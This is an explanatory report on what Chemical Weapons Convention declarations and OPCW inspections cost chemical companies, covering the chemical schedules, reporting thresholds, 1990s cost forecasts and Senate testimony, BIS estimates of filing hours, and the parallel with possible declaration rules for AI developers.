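# What Chemical Weapons Convention declarations and inspections cost chemical companies, and what AI companies might face under similar rules

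## What does the Convention require of a chemical company?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is an international treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an intergovernmental body in The Hague, checks that members comply. A company that makes or handles more than a set amount of certain chemicals must report this activity each year in a declaration, and may have to let OPCW inspectors into its plant to check the declaration against what they find. Some proposals would ask AI developers and data-centre operators for similar declarations, and the chemical industry's experience gives some indication of what these would cost companies.

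Most OPCW inspections now take place at industrial sites. The United States, the last member with a declared stockpile of chemical weapons, finished destroying it in July 2023. In 2024, 200 of the OPCW's 229 inspections were of industrial facilities (OPCW, 2025).

### Why a weapons treaty covers an ink factory

Manufacturers use thiodiglycol as a solvent in pen ink and textile dyeing, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas. Banning it would hurt ink makers and dyers, while if the treaty ignored it, nobody would track companies' stocks of a main ingredient of a chemical weapon.

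Thiodiglycol stays legal under the treaty, but governments must report on the plants that make or use it in quantity. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, this reporting is meant to ensure that such chemicals are used only for purposes the treaty permits.

The Convention sorts the chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by weighing their danger against their ordinary uses. Schedule 1 holds toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, such as nerve agents and mustard gas, though doctors treat some cancers with minute amounts of nitrogen mustard. Schedule 2 holds chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, that could go into weapons and have some legitimate uses, but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry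 makes in bulk, such as phosgene and triethanolamine. Phosgene is a former war gas that is now a raw material for many organic compounds. Triethanolamine goes into toiletries and detergents, but it can also be used to make nitrogen mustard.

The Convention also covers a much broader class, the unscheduled discrete organic chemicals, or UDOCs. These are carbon compounds that appear on none of the three schedules, except carbon's oxides and sulphides and the metal carbonates. The treaty covers their larger producers because of the plants' equipment. The OPCW has explained that the configuration and complexity of the plants' processes could allow an operator to convert them to weapons work. OPCW documents therefore call the plants "other chemical production facilities". A lower threshold applies to UDOCs that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine ("PSF chemicals"), elements that occur in nerve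 agents and mustard gas.

### Thresholds for declaring and for inspection

Each member state has a national authority, the government body that deals with the OPCW on its behalf. Britain's is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* sets out the threshold quantities for Schedules 2 and 3 and for UDOCs. Companies declare by plant site, which means one or more plants at one location under one operator. All quantities in the table are per year.

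| Class | Activity that triggers a plant site's declaration | Declare above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | 100 g | 100 g |
| Schedule 2A* (the incapacitating agent BZ) | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A (other toxic chemicals) | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
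| Schedule 2B (precursors, including thiodiglycol) | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| UDOCs | Production | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| PSF chemicals | Production | 30 tonnes of any one chemical | 200 tonnes of UDOCs in all, PSF chemicals included |

Under the Convention, a plant processes a chemical when it mixes, purifies or formulates it without turning it into another chemical, as an ink maker does with a solvent. It consumes the chemical when a reaction turns it into another one. For Schedule 3 chemicals and UDOCs, only production counts towards a plant-site declaration, so a detergent factory that buys its triethanolamine does not have to make one for that chemical.

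US plant sites and trading companies must also report imports and exports of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above set quantities, and give the government advance notice of any shipment of a Schedule 1 chemical, however small. Britain requires reports even below the treaty's thresholds. Firms there report any quantity of a Schedule 2 chemical that they make, use or trade, and any quantity of a Schedule 3 chemical that they make or trade. The national authority adds the small amounts to national totals. A company that only trades, or that reports only for those totals, does not face routine inspection.

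The inspection threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals is ten times the declaration threshold. A fair number of sites fall between the two, so they file declarations every year but need not expect an inspection. An ordinary UDOC producer becomes subject to both declaration and inspection at 200 tonnes.

UDOC producers are also the typical declarants. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the CWC rules for industry and must justify the paperwork to the White House budget office every few years. In its latest justification, the *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2025), BIS notes that most declarations come from sites that made UDOCs or PSF chemicals, and that these declarations involve the fewest forms. Of the 654 declarations, reports and notices that BIS received from companies in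 a year, 498 concerned UDOCs, about three in four. UDOC producers make up an even larger share in Britain, where the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) lists 66 organisations that declared UDOC production in 2025, against nine for Schedule 2, one for Schedule 1 and none for Schedule 3.

The typical declaring company makes ordinary organic chemicals, has no listed substance on site, and fills in a short form once a year. An average cost per declaration mostly reflects companies like this, but the ink maker with a Schedule 2 chemical has more to do.

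### One declaration, from the plant to The Hague

Suppose a US ink plant mixed five tonnes of thiodiglycol into its products in 2025, and a similar amount in both 2024 and 2026. Each year's amount is above the one-tonne threshold for declaration and below the ten-tonne threshold for inspection.

The OPCW receives two reports on the plant's 2025 activity. The first is a forecast, which the government had to deliver by 1 November 2024. If the plant's plans then changed in certain ways, it had to send BIS a further declaration of "additionally planned activities". The second is a record of what happened, due at the OPCW by 31 March 2026. To prepare that record, the plant has to check its data for 2023 to 2025, because crossing the threshold in any of those years requires a declaration, but it reports figures only for 2025. If the plant had stopped using thiodiglycol in 2025, it would still have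 filed, with a zero on the form, so that the OPCW could follow the trend.

The company sends its forms to BIS, on paper or through a secure website. BIS staff check them for completeness and accuracy and compile the data from all US sites into a report for the State Department, which is formally the US national authority. The State Department combines this report with declarations from the Defense Department and other agencies and sends everything to the OPCW. In Britain, one office collects the declarations through an online database and sends them directly to the OPCW.

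The treaty's deadlines bind governments. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) gives the dates for a recent cycle:

| Declaration | Treaty deadline | Recent date |
|---|---|---|
| Planned activity, Schedule 1 | 90 days before the year begins | 2 October 2025, for 2026 |
| Planned activity, Schedules 2 and 3 | 60 days before the year begins | 1 November 2025, for 2026 |
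| Past activity, all classes including UDOCs | 90 days after the year ends | 31 March 2026, for 2025 |

UDOC producers make no forecast, which is one reason their workload is light. Companies in every class have to file with their own government before these dates, so that officials have time to check and compile the data. A plant that closes its books in January may therefore have only weeks to produce its figures.

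Governments often file their declarations late. Of the 90 states that declared industrial activity for 2024, 21 did so after the deadline, though the United States and the United Kingdom were on time. The year before, 88 states had something to declare and 77% of them were on time, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025).

### How many sites, and how many inspections

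A routine inspection is a visit to check a declaration and implies no suspicion of wrongdoing. The treaty also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection on another member's territory. No member has yet done so, so in practice companies have had only routine inspections.

The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections across 39 countries in 2025: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at UDOC plants. The total was also 200 in 2024, down from 241 a year at the time of the OPCW's 3,000th industry inspection. The organisation plans 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though the Director-General warned in March 2026 that travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. Inspectors completed 4,891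 industry inspections in more than 80 countries between 1997 and the end of August 2025, according to the OPCW.

The counts of sites are older. The American Chemical Society reported more than 5,000 declared industrial sites as of June 2014, of which inspectors had visited over 2,000. According to an old OPCW notice about the inspection of the 1,000th UDOC site, nearly 5,000 sites were open to inspection, about 85% of them UDOC plants. The present total may well differ. For example, the number of British UDOC declarants fell from 91 in 2014 to 66 in 2025.

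Taken with the 200 inspections of 2025, the old figure implies that a site open to inspection could expect a visit about once in 25 years on average. By the same rough calculation, the yearly chance was about one in 33 for a UDOC plant and one in 11 for a site with scheduled chemicals. Most declaring companies therefore only file an annual form in a given year, and a few are also inspected. In 2024, each inspection of a Schedule 2 site took the OPCW about 18 inspector-days (one inspector working for one day), compared with about eight for a UDOC plant.

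### The kinds of work involved

Estimates of what the treaty costs a company differ partly because they count different things. Every company that might be covered must first find out whether the rules apply, even if it never files. A speciality manufacturer has to compare its product list with the schedules and add up its output of organic chemicals to see whether it exceeds 200 tonnes. BIS keeps a telephone line and an email account partly for companies that cannot tell whether they are covered. Estimates based on the declarations received leave out a firm that spends two days finding out that it has nothing to declare.

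A covered company must then gather its data. It cannot simply reuse what it already sends to environmental regulators because, according to BIS, US environmental rules omit some of the treaty's chemicals, apply to manufacturers but not to firms that process or consume chemicals, and allow more time. Filing the declaration takes less work than gathering the data. A UDOC producer can certify that nothing has changed since last year instead of completing the full declaration, but BIS assumes that this saves only some typing, because collecting the supporting documents takes just as long.

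US companies must keep those documents for five years. BIS estimates that, in the worst case, the largest companies produce 750 pages of supporting records a year and so have 3,750 pages in storage at any time. BIS no longer counts the cost of filing cabinets and the office space they occupy, reasoning that companies now keep such records electronically.

Hosting inspectors is a much greater burden, and the work begins before they arrive. Staff pull records, review past declarations and write a briefing about the site. They also identify confidential business information, meaning trade secrets and commercial data that the company wants to keep from competitors. US law shields this information from public records requests and sets penalties for officials or inspectors who disclose it unlawfully. Staff must still decide beforehand what inspectors may see, which takes time from engineers and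 perhaps lawyers. Counts of staff hours also leave out the larger fear, that a secret will leak.

Lost production is the hardest cost to measure. A plant may have to stop a line during a visit, and in a small firm, escorting the inspectors takes people away from running the business. BIS acknowledges such indirect costs and calls them non-quantifiable. US rules require every inspected facility to report its total inspection costs to BIS within 90 days. They encourage but don't require it to list wages, the production of records and any shutdown separately, so a single reported figure may combine all three.

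## What did governments and companies expect it to cost before it began?

US officials and companies estimated these costs years before most American plants had to file anything. Their estimates ranged from $10,000 to $500,000 for a single inspection, and from 2,000 to more than 11,000 for the number of plants or firms that would have to declare. Most of the figures come from a 1993 study for Congress, an April 1997 Senate hearing and a November 1999 Commerce Department assessment.

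The 1999 assessment was still a forecast, although the treaty had been in force for two and a half years. Congress did not pass the law applying the treaty to American companies until October 1998, and the Commerce Department was still finishing its rules a year later.

### The 1993 study

The earliest estimates are in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised Congress on technical questions. OTA expected the paperwork to cost large chemical companies little, because they already employed many people to report to regulators. At one manufacturer with about 50,000 employees, about 1,700 spent most of their time on data for federal and state agencies. The largest companies told OTA that they did not expect staff or compliance costs to rise significantly.

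OTA did not estimate the dollar cost of a declaration, but it expected the burden to be proportionately heavier for small companies, especially the 230 or so custom manufacturers that made chemicals in batches to order. Most of these manufacturers had fewer than 100 employees. Those that worked with scheduled chemicals would have to forecast a year's production without knowing what customers would order, then amend the forecast whenever an unexpected order came in.

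OTA had two figures for the cost of inspections. The lower one came from the first American trial inspection, one of more than 200 trials that governments held while they negotiated and prepared for the treaty. It took place in February 1989 at an Akzo Chemicals plant in West Virginia that made a Schedule 2 chemical. The company reported spending $10,000 on 100 hours of staff time to prepare. Industry representatives warned OTA that this figure was doubtful because a real inspection by foreign nationals would probably follow different procedures.

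The higher figure, $200,000 to $500,000 per facility, came from the Defense Department. It applied to large, complex sites with secrets to protect, such as a factory making materials for stealth aircraft. Such a site would have to train escorts, cover sensitive equipment and hold mock inspections. OTA suspected that this estimate was too high, because some of the costs would be one-time, the department had probably assumed too many staff, and plants would get quicker with practice.

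Neither figure described a full inspection of an ordinary chemical plant, but people soon overlooked this. At the 1997 hearing, an oil company cited OTA for an estimate of $10,000 to $50,000 per visit, but OTA's discussion of inspection costs contains no such range. At the same hearing, the president of a business group gave a range of $10,000 to $500,000, which matches OTA's lowest and highest figures, so the oil company may have dropped a zero from the upper figure.

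### What companies told the Senate

On 15 April 1997, two weeks before the treaty took effect, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard evidence on how it would affect American business (*Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). The Senate had not yet voted on ratification. Jesse Helms, the committee's Republican chairman, opposed it, and Joseph Biden, its senior Democrat, supported it.

Of the companies that gave figures, Dixie Chemical was the closest to a typical declarant. It made speciality organic chemicals in Texas, had about 200 employees and produced nothing on the three schedules, so it would declare only as a producer of unscheduled organic chemicals. Ralph Johnson, its vice president for environmental affairs, testified that the declaration would take some additional time but was "not unduly burdensome". He expected an inspection to cost "up to maybe $50,000", based on the cost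 of Environmental Protection Agency inspections. He called this "not a perfect number", but said it was not a total guess. He was more worried about the possible loss of trade secrets than about the expense.

Sterling Chemicals expected to pay far more. Its chief executive, Robert Roten, wrote to the committee that preparing for and completing one inspection would cost at least $200,000 to $300,000, not counting any duplicate sampling or instrument checks. He gave no breakdown. He added that the company had cut its staff to stay competitive and did not have enough people left to handle the extra record-keeping. However, another Sterling executive, J. Virgil Waggoner, had just signed a letter from the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) urging senators to ratify the treaty.

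The largest company estimate came from Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner. Paul Eisman, its senior vice president for refining, wrote that compliance could cost as much as $500,000 a year across the company's three US refineries, not counting the cost of any inspections. He wrote that the refineries would have to report, "at a minimum", chlorine, sulphur, hydrogen, hydrogen chloride, sulphuric acid, ammonia and sodium hydroxide.

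None of the seven is on the treaty's schedules, and none contains carbon, so they cannot count as unscheduled organic chemicals either. The refineries' main products were also outside the rules. The treaty leaves out pure hydrocarbons, and the Commerce Department told the same hearing that plants refining sulphur-containing crude oil were exempt. A refinery that also made other organic chemicals might have had something to declare, but nothing on Eisman's list was a reason to expect a bill of $500,000. He acknowledged that the company had made only a "cursory review" and did not thoroughly understand the treaty.

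Biden missed the mistake too. He replied, correctly, that Ultramar would have no obligations if it only bought and used the chemicals, but he wrongly said it would have some if it produced them in large enough quantities.

Another witness, Wayne Spears, described a cost that no estimate included. He owned a company with 1,100 employees that made plastic pipe fittings, and he testified that he would not go ahead with a planned half-million square feet of factory space, and some 200 new jobs, while he was unsure what the treaty would require of him. After Spears had left the hearing, Biden said that the company was "not even in the game". It used acetone and resins, and a firm that only uses such chemicals has nothing to declare.

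### The cost of declarations, and the industry association's answer

Most of the company figures were for inspections. For declarations, Helms read out estimates that companies had made from the Commerce Department's draft rules and instructions. The lowest were $1,500 to $2,000, for two small producers of unscheduled organic chemicals, and the highest was $250,000, for a large diversified company. He did not name the firms.

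Supporters of the treaty answered that companies did not yet have the data for reliable estimates, and that the first declaration would be the hardest. *Important Questions Remain* (1997), by the Senate Republican Policy Committee (RPC), includes both arguments. Kevin Kearns, the head of the business group that gave the $10,000 to $500,000 range, thought officials were counting the wrong work. He told the senators that filling in a form might take a couple of hours, but a company could spend hundreds of hours finding out whether it used the chemicals at all.

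CMA disagreed with the companies that forecast high costs. It had 192 members, and OTA wrote in 1993 that its member companies had more than 90% of US chemical production capacity. Its president, Frederick Webber, testified that CMA had field-tested the declaration forms and found the requirements "reasonable and manageable". He said only about 200 US facilities would face both declarations and inspections.

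That number applied only to the first few years. Inspections of plants making unscheduled organic chemicals could not start until the treaty had been in force for three years, and Webber conceded under questioning that these plants might be inspected later. They now receive most of the OPCW's industry inspections worldwide. Still, the treaty capped routine inspections of Schedule 3 and unscheduled-chemical sites at 20 a year in any one country, which limited how many American plants could be affected.

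Webber gave a dollar figure for staying out of the treaty, but none for a declaration or an inspection. The treaty restricts its members' trade with non-members, and CMA estimated that staying out would put $500 million to $600 million a year of US trade in Schedule 2 chemicals at risk. CMA had earlier described the $600 million as exports alone, but Webber corrected this to imports and exports combined when Helms pressed him.

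### Two thousand firms or eight thousand?

The two sides also disagreed about how many companies the treaty would affect. In 1993 OTA reported preliminary estimates of 200 to 300 US plants above the Schedule 2 threshold, roughly 1,000 above the Schedule 3 threshold and at least 10,000 that made enough unscheduled organic chemicals to have to declare them. The figures came from an interview with a consultant to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the government body then responsible for such treaties.

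Helms told the hearing that the official count had fallen from 11,200 facilities in 1993 to 6,300 in October 1994, 3,000 in May 1996 and 2,000 by the time he spoke. He accused the administration of "low-balling" the number to calm the Senate. Biden read out the administration's explanation that further analysis had shown many companies fell below the thresholds, and that planned exemptions would exclude whole industries, such as brewing, and much of the plastics industry.

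Helms also objected that most companies had never replied to the government's survey. He said officials had no new information on 5,583 facilities, and only 668 had acknowledged that they would have obligations. He thought this left the administration no basis for lowering its estimate. The number of sites eventually declared was much closer to 668 than to any of the forecasts.

Opponents said the convention would affect 3,000 to 8,000 businesses. Helms gave that range at the hearing, and the National Center's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) also gives the higher number. Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher, used the 8,000 figure too, and listed brewers, food processors, carmakers and manufacturers of ballpoint pen ink among the affected industries. He was wrong about brewers, who were exempt because beer is made by a biological process, but some ink makers would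 have to declare.

### The Commerce Department's assessment of 1999

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Two and a half years later, the Commerce Department had to estimate the costs of its own regulations, as an executive order required for major rules. Its Bureau of Export Administration (BXA, now called BIS) did so in *Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of BXA Regulation* (1999).

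BXA took the State Department's estimates of how many companies would file and multiplied them by the hours it expected each kind of declaration to take:

| Type of filing | Companies | Total hours, first year |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 declarations | 36 | 382 |
| Schedule 1 advance notices | 36 | 18 |
| Schedule 2 declarations | 62 | 738 |
| Schedule 3 declarations | 156 | 390 |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 1,911 | 10,128 |
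| **Total as published** | **2,201** | **11,656** |

The total of 2,201 seems to count the 36 Schedule 1 companies twice, once for their declarations and once for their notices of shipments. Counting them once gives 2,165. The double counting doesn't affect the hours, because the notices were extra work.

BXA valued an hour of work at $27, the pay of a fairly senior civil servant, and added 20% for overheads. Engineers and lawyers at a chemical company may well have cost more per hour. At BXA's rate, all declarations together would cost $377,654, or about $174 per company. BXA based the number of hours on a field test with nine companies, only four of which tried the form for unscheduled organic chemicals. Those four results were the basis for 87% of the forecast hours.

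Inspections made up most of the expected cost. BXA assumed 40 inspections a year at $54,172 each, including preparation and the cost report the company must file afterwards. It expected the inspections to take companies a total of 23,053 hours a year, about twice as long as all the declarations.

| Expected annual cost | To industry | To government |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | $377,654 | $1,081,528 |
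| 40 inspections | $2,166,880 | $4,409,600 |
| Total | $2,544,534 | $5,491,128 |

BXA thus expected the government to spend more than twice as much as industry, even though its figure for handling declarations covered only the Commerce Department. Its industry total left out indirect costs, such as lost business, and an estimated $115,552 a year for office space to keep companies' records. BXA expected the total to fall each year as companies gained experience.

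The $54,172 was an average from two mock inspections, one at a Schedule 1 facility and one at a Schedule 2 facility, and 85% of the forecast cost to industry was based on them. BXA did not test a plant that made only unscheduled organic chemicals, though the great majority of companies on its list were of this kind. It expected an inspection of such a plant to last two days, compared with up to five at a Schedule 1 facility, so the average was probably too high for a company like Dixie.

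### Far fewer companies declared

By 2006 about 640 US plant sites had declared, less than a third of the number in BXA's forecast.

| Estimate or count | Number | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1993 | at least 11,200 | plants |
| Treaty opponents, April 1997 | 3,000 to 8,000 | companies |
| Commerce Department, April 1997 | about 2,000 | plant sites |
| Bureau of Export Administration, November 1999 | 2,201 | companies |
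| Declared by 2006 | about 640 | plant sites |

BXA's forecast of 2,201 companies was too high even allowing for the difference between companies and plant sites. One company can own several sites, so the 640 declared sites belonged to at most 640 companies. BXA may also have been counting sites, since its number is close to the 2,000 plant sites that Commerce had forecast in 1997. Either way, the forecast was more than three times too high, and by the same measure the opponents' figure of 8,000 was at least twelve times too high.

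An early count of affected companies was also low. The GAO, Congress's audit office, testified in 2000 that the treaty directly affected over 300 US companies. BXA had expected 1,911 companies to file for unscheduled organic chemicals alone, and BIS now receives about 500 such filings a year.

BXA's rules explain part of the gap. They exempted oil refinery products, food ingredients and mixtures containing less than 30% of a Schedule 2 chemical. BXA also applied the declaration thresholds to each plant rather than to the whole site. In one of its examples, a site has three plants that make 90, 30 and 10 kilograms of a Schedule 2 chemical with a 100-kilogram threshold. The site makes 130 kilograms in all but has nothing to declare, because no single plant exceeds the threshold.

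BXA believed its exemptions for unscheduled organic chemicals excused a "substantial" number of companies, but it did not know how many. When it revised the rule, it expected a new requirement to produce up to 20 extra declarations. It assumed the wider exemptions would cancel these out, so it left its totals unchanged.

BXA's estimate for the paperwork would have been much lower if it had known the true number of declarants. At its average of $174 per declaration, 640 declarations would have cost about $110,000 a year, assuming its estimates of the hours were right. The 40 inspections would then have made up about 95% of the cost to industry.

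### Why the estimates differed so much

Both sides were trying to win a Senate vote that required a two-thirds majority, so opponents could defeat the treaty with little more than a third of the senators. High costs to small business were a good argument for them, and they faced no consequences if a forecast later proved too high. Companies had their own reasons for caution. Kearns pointed out that a mistake could bring a fine of up to $50,000, so his members would check everything before filing. Several witnesses were also thinking of challenge inspections, which would be far more disruptive than routine ones.

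The administration needed the Senate's consent, and its Commerce Department was going to run the system, so it had good reason to stress how short the forms were. Its witness, William Reinsch, held up the three-page form for unscheduled organic chemicals to show the senators how simple it was. But the form's length didn't indicate how much time companies would need to gather the figures.

CMA had worked on the treaty for nearly 20 years and helped write the inspection procedures. Its larger members already had staff to deal with regulators, and they stood to lose trade if the United States stayed out. OTA noted that the industry also expected serious damage to its public image if it opposed a ban on chemical weapons.

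Some opponents suspected that CMA also wanted to limit competition. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary who had also run a large company, had told the committee a week earlier that big firms cope well with regulation and that this helps keep smaller competitors out. Forbes repeated the argument, though neither offered evidence that it explained CMA's position. Webber said a third of CMA's members had annual sales below $100 million.

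Johnson of Dixie Chemical had less at stake in the outcome than most of the others. He supported the treaty's aim, worried about inspections and left the decision to the Senate. His guess of up to $50,000 was close to BXA's later average of $54,172, though the two figures had quite different origins. It also falls within the $6,000 to $107,000 range that companies reported to the GAO after the first real inspections. Sterling's minimum of $200,000 was nearly twice the top of that range.

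## How many hours does a US declaration take?

BIS estimates that a plant site making unscheduled organic chemicals (UDOCs) spends 5.3 hours a year on its declaration, or about $300 at the hourly rate BIS uses. It estimates 2.5 hours for a Schedule 3 declaration and 11.9 for a Schedule 2 declaration. BIS still takes all three figures from the nine-company field test that the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) ran before the rules took effect at the end of 1999. Over 90% of its current total for declarations depends on how long four companies spent on one form.

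### The field test and the page count

Four of the nine companies tried the UDOC declaration and took 5.3 hours on average. Two tried the Schedule 3 declaration and averaged 2.5 hours. For Schedules 1 and 2, BXA calculated the hours from the length of the forms. It counted the UDOC declaration as four pages and assumed that every page of the other declarations would take as long as one of those:

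- UDOC: 5.3 hours ÷ 4 pages = 1.325 hours per page
- Schedule 1: 8 pages × 1.325 hours = 10.6 hours
- Schedule 2: 9 pages × 1.325 hours = 11.9 hours

BXA showed its working only for Schedule 1. The nine pages for Schedule 2 are what 11.9 hours implies.

Some pages probably take longer than others. A UDOC producer mostly ticks boxes for broad ranges of output, while a Schedule 2 site must go through three years of data on what it produced, processed and consumed. A Schedule 3 declaration also took less time than its page count suggests. It has at least four pages in BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (2025), which would mean 5.3 hours or more, but the two companies that tried it needed less than half that.

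BIS's 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* also gives two page counts for the UDOC declaration, four in this calculation and three in another. The declaration has three pages in the current handbook. Dividing by three instead of four would raise the Schedule 2 estimate to 15.9 hours.

With only four results, one slow company could have greatly changed the national total. If one of the four had taken ten hours longer, the UDOC average would have been 7.8 hours and the 2025 total for all declarations about 5,300 hours instead of 3,698.

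### How BIS reaches 15,815 hours

To get a national total, BIS multiplies the hours for each kind of filing by the number it received. The last column below shows the cost of those hours at $56.52 an hour, the rate BIS used in 2025.

| Filing or request | Hours each | Number | Total hours | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 declarations and reports | 10.6 | 2 | 21 | $599 |
| Schedule 2 declarations and reports | 11.9 | 64 | 762 | $673 |
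| Schedule 3 declarations and reports | 2.5 | 86 | 215 | $141 |
| UDOC declarations | 5.3 | 363 | 1,924 | $300 |
| UDOC "No Changes" forms | 5.1 | 129 | 658 | $288 |
| UDOC "Change in Inspection Status" forms | 5.1 | 6 | 31 | $288 |
| Schedule 1 advance notices | 0.17 | 4 | 2 | $10 |
| Requests from BIS for compliance information | 1.7 | 50 (estimate) | 85 | $96 |
| **Declarations and related work** | | **704** | **3,698** | |
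| Inspections | 577 | 21 | 12,117 | |
| **Total** | | **725** | **15,815** | |

The 577 hours for an inspection still come from the two mock inspections. The number of compliance requests is a guess because BIS has no electronic system to track them.

At $56.52 an hour, the 15,815 hours cost $893,863. Declarations and related work account for about $209,000 of that and take 3,698 hours, less than two full-time employees work in a year. BIS counts three full-time employees of its own to handle the filings, so by its figures the government spends more time on the declarations than all the companies together.

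The cost to companies is probably higher than $209,000, even if the estimate of hours is right. As late as 2016, BIS added 20% to the companies' hourly rate for overheads. It no longer does, though it still adds 20% for its own staff. Adding 20% for companies too would bring their cost to about $251,000.

The public notice for the 2025 renewal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), lists the "Estimated Number of Respondents" as 725. That number is the sum of 654 filings, 50 compliance requests and 21 inspections, not a count of companies, and one company can account for several of these. A site may file under more than one class of chemical, and a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 site usually files both a forecast and a record of the past year.

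The 725 responses average nearly 22 hours each, although the notice gives a range of 10 minutes to 12 hours per response. Inspections, at 577 hours each, raise the average. Without inspections and compliance requests, the average filing takes about 5.5 hours.

The notice also lists the annual cost to the public as zero. Officials report the value of staff time separately from other costs, and BIS no longer counts the cost of storing records, so there were presumably no costs left to enter.

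The method probably overstates the time some filings take. BIS counts amendments the same way as full declarations, so it may assign the full 5.3 or 11.9 hours to a company that only corrects an earlier form. The ink plant described earlier files both a forecast and a record for its Schedule 2 chemical each year, so it would count twice, for a total of 23.8 hours, or about $1,345. However, the 11.9 hours may already allow for pages that only one of the two filings needs.

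The counts are probably from 2018. BIS describes them as the actual numbers received but does not give a year, and every one of them, including the 21 inspections, matches the figures that the Department of Commerce reported in 2019 for 2018. If BIS carried them over, the 2025 total reflects the workload of seven years earlier.

### Gathering the figures takes nearly all the time

BIS assumes that the one-page "No Changes" form saves a UDOC producer only typing time. It estimated that typing one page instead of three takes 0.2 hours (12 minutes) less, so it subtracted that from 5.3 hours to get 5.1.

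By this calculation, a company that uses the short form still does about 96% of the work. The 129 short forms in the 2025 table together save companies 26 hours a year, worth less than $1,500.

The full declaration is short too. On the first page, a senior manager certifies that the information is correct. On the second, the company gives its address, the site's latitude and longitude, and a contact whom officials can reach at any hour. On the third, it enters its product codes and the approximate number of plants making UDOCs, then ticks a range for total output: 200 to 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or over 10,000 tonnes. If any plant made over 30 tonnes of a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, the company also sorts those plants by output.

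To tick the right box, however, someone has to add up every organic chemical the site made by synthesis, leaving out exempt ones such as polymers. Four respondents told the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) that finding and measuring UDOCs in complex mixtures was excessively burdensome, and asked it to exempt low concentrations. BXA refused because the treaty did not specifically allow such an exemption (*Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, 1999).

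BIS did not test the assumption that the short form requires just as much data gathering. It proposed the form in 2004, years after the field test. The figure of 5.1 hours is probably too high for some sites. A plant that makes a steady 5,000 tonnes a year is in the middle of its range, and its manager may know without recalculating that it is still in that range. A site making about 1,000 tonnes has to check more carefully.

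A company can use the short form only if nothing has changed except the name of the certifying official and the dates. If its inspection contact has a new telephone number or email address, the company must file the full declaration, even if its production is identical.

Electronic filing should also have saved some time. BIS opened its filing website in 2004, and 39% of facilities used it in 2005. BIS says the website has considerably reduced the burden, but has never lowered its figure of 5.3 hours. If typing takes as little time as BIS assumes, filing online could not have saved much.

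### Why companies could not reuse other records

Chemical companies already reported a lot to the government before the treaty, and officials considered using that information instead. A Defense Nuclear Agency study concluded that existing state and federal reports lacked the detail the treaty required. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed in 1993 and found that the necessary information differed "both quantitatively and qualitatively" from what companies collected for their own management or for domestic regulators. BIS still cites both studies, along with the gaps in coverage and the shorter deadlines described earlier, to explain why it cannot "piggyback" on environmental reports.

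The Department of Commerce acknowledged in 2019 that companies already keep most, if not all, of the records needed for a declaration, because environmental, workplace safety or financial regulators require them. But these records are not normally in a format that suits a declaration. For example, an environmental report might list emissions of a substance, while the declaration requires the total amount that each plant made. Someone at the company has to convert one into the other, which probably takes much of the 5.1 hours.

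BXA first proposed that companies submit the past year's figures by 13 February. Several objected that many firms would not have compiled the data by then, because of ordinary business cycles and the way they tracked inventory, and would have to change their internal procedures to meet the date. BXA moved the deadline to 28 February, which still applies to UDOC producers.

According to BIS's *5-Year Review of Industry Implementation* (2006), companies sometimes took a shortcut and prepared declarations from accounting data, such as sales, instead of from records of what the plant had produced, processed or consumed. These declarations were wrong, and the companies had to amend them. It happened most often when staff away from the plant, such as at corporate headquarters, did the paperwork.

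Sales and production can differ widely. A plant may store part of its output, or use a chemical on site to make something else and never sell it. Schedule 3 producers have a box on their form for this second case. Even an accurate sales ledger would omit that production. BIS told companies to base their declarations on the activity itself and encouraged plant sites to change how they collected data.

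### Three plants and nothing to declare

A company can do most of this work and then find that it has nothing to file. BXA's example of a site with three plants shows how. The chemical is PFIB, a toxic Schedule 2 chemical with a threshold of 100 kilograms, and the full figures for the previous year, in kilograms, are:

| | Produced | Processed | Consumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 90 | 50 | 50 |
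| Plant B | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Plant C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Whole site | 130 | 90 | 90 |

The site does not have to file a declaration, because no single plant exceeds the threshold. BXA also decided that a plant need not add its activities together. In a second example, a plant produces 50 kilograms, processes 50 and consumes 50. The total is 150 kilograms, but no single activity exceeds 100, so the plant has nothing to declare. In a third example, one plant produces 110 kilograms. This site must file, but it reports only the 110 kilograms, not the smaller amounts its other plants produced.

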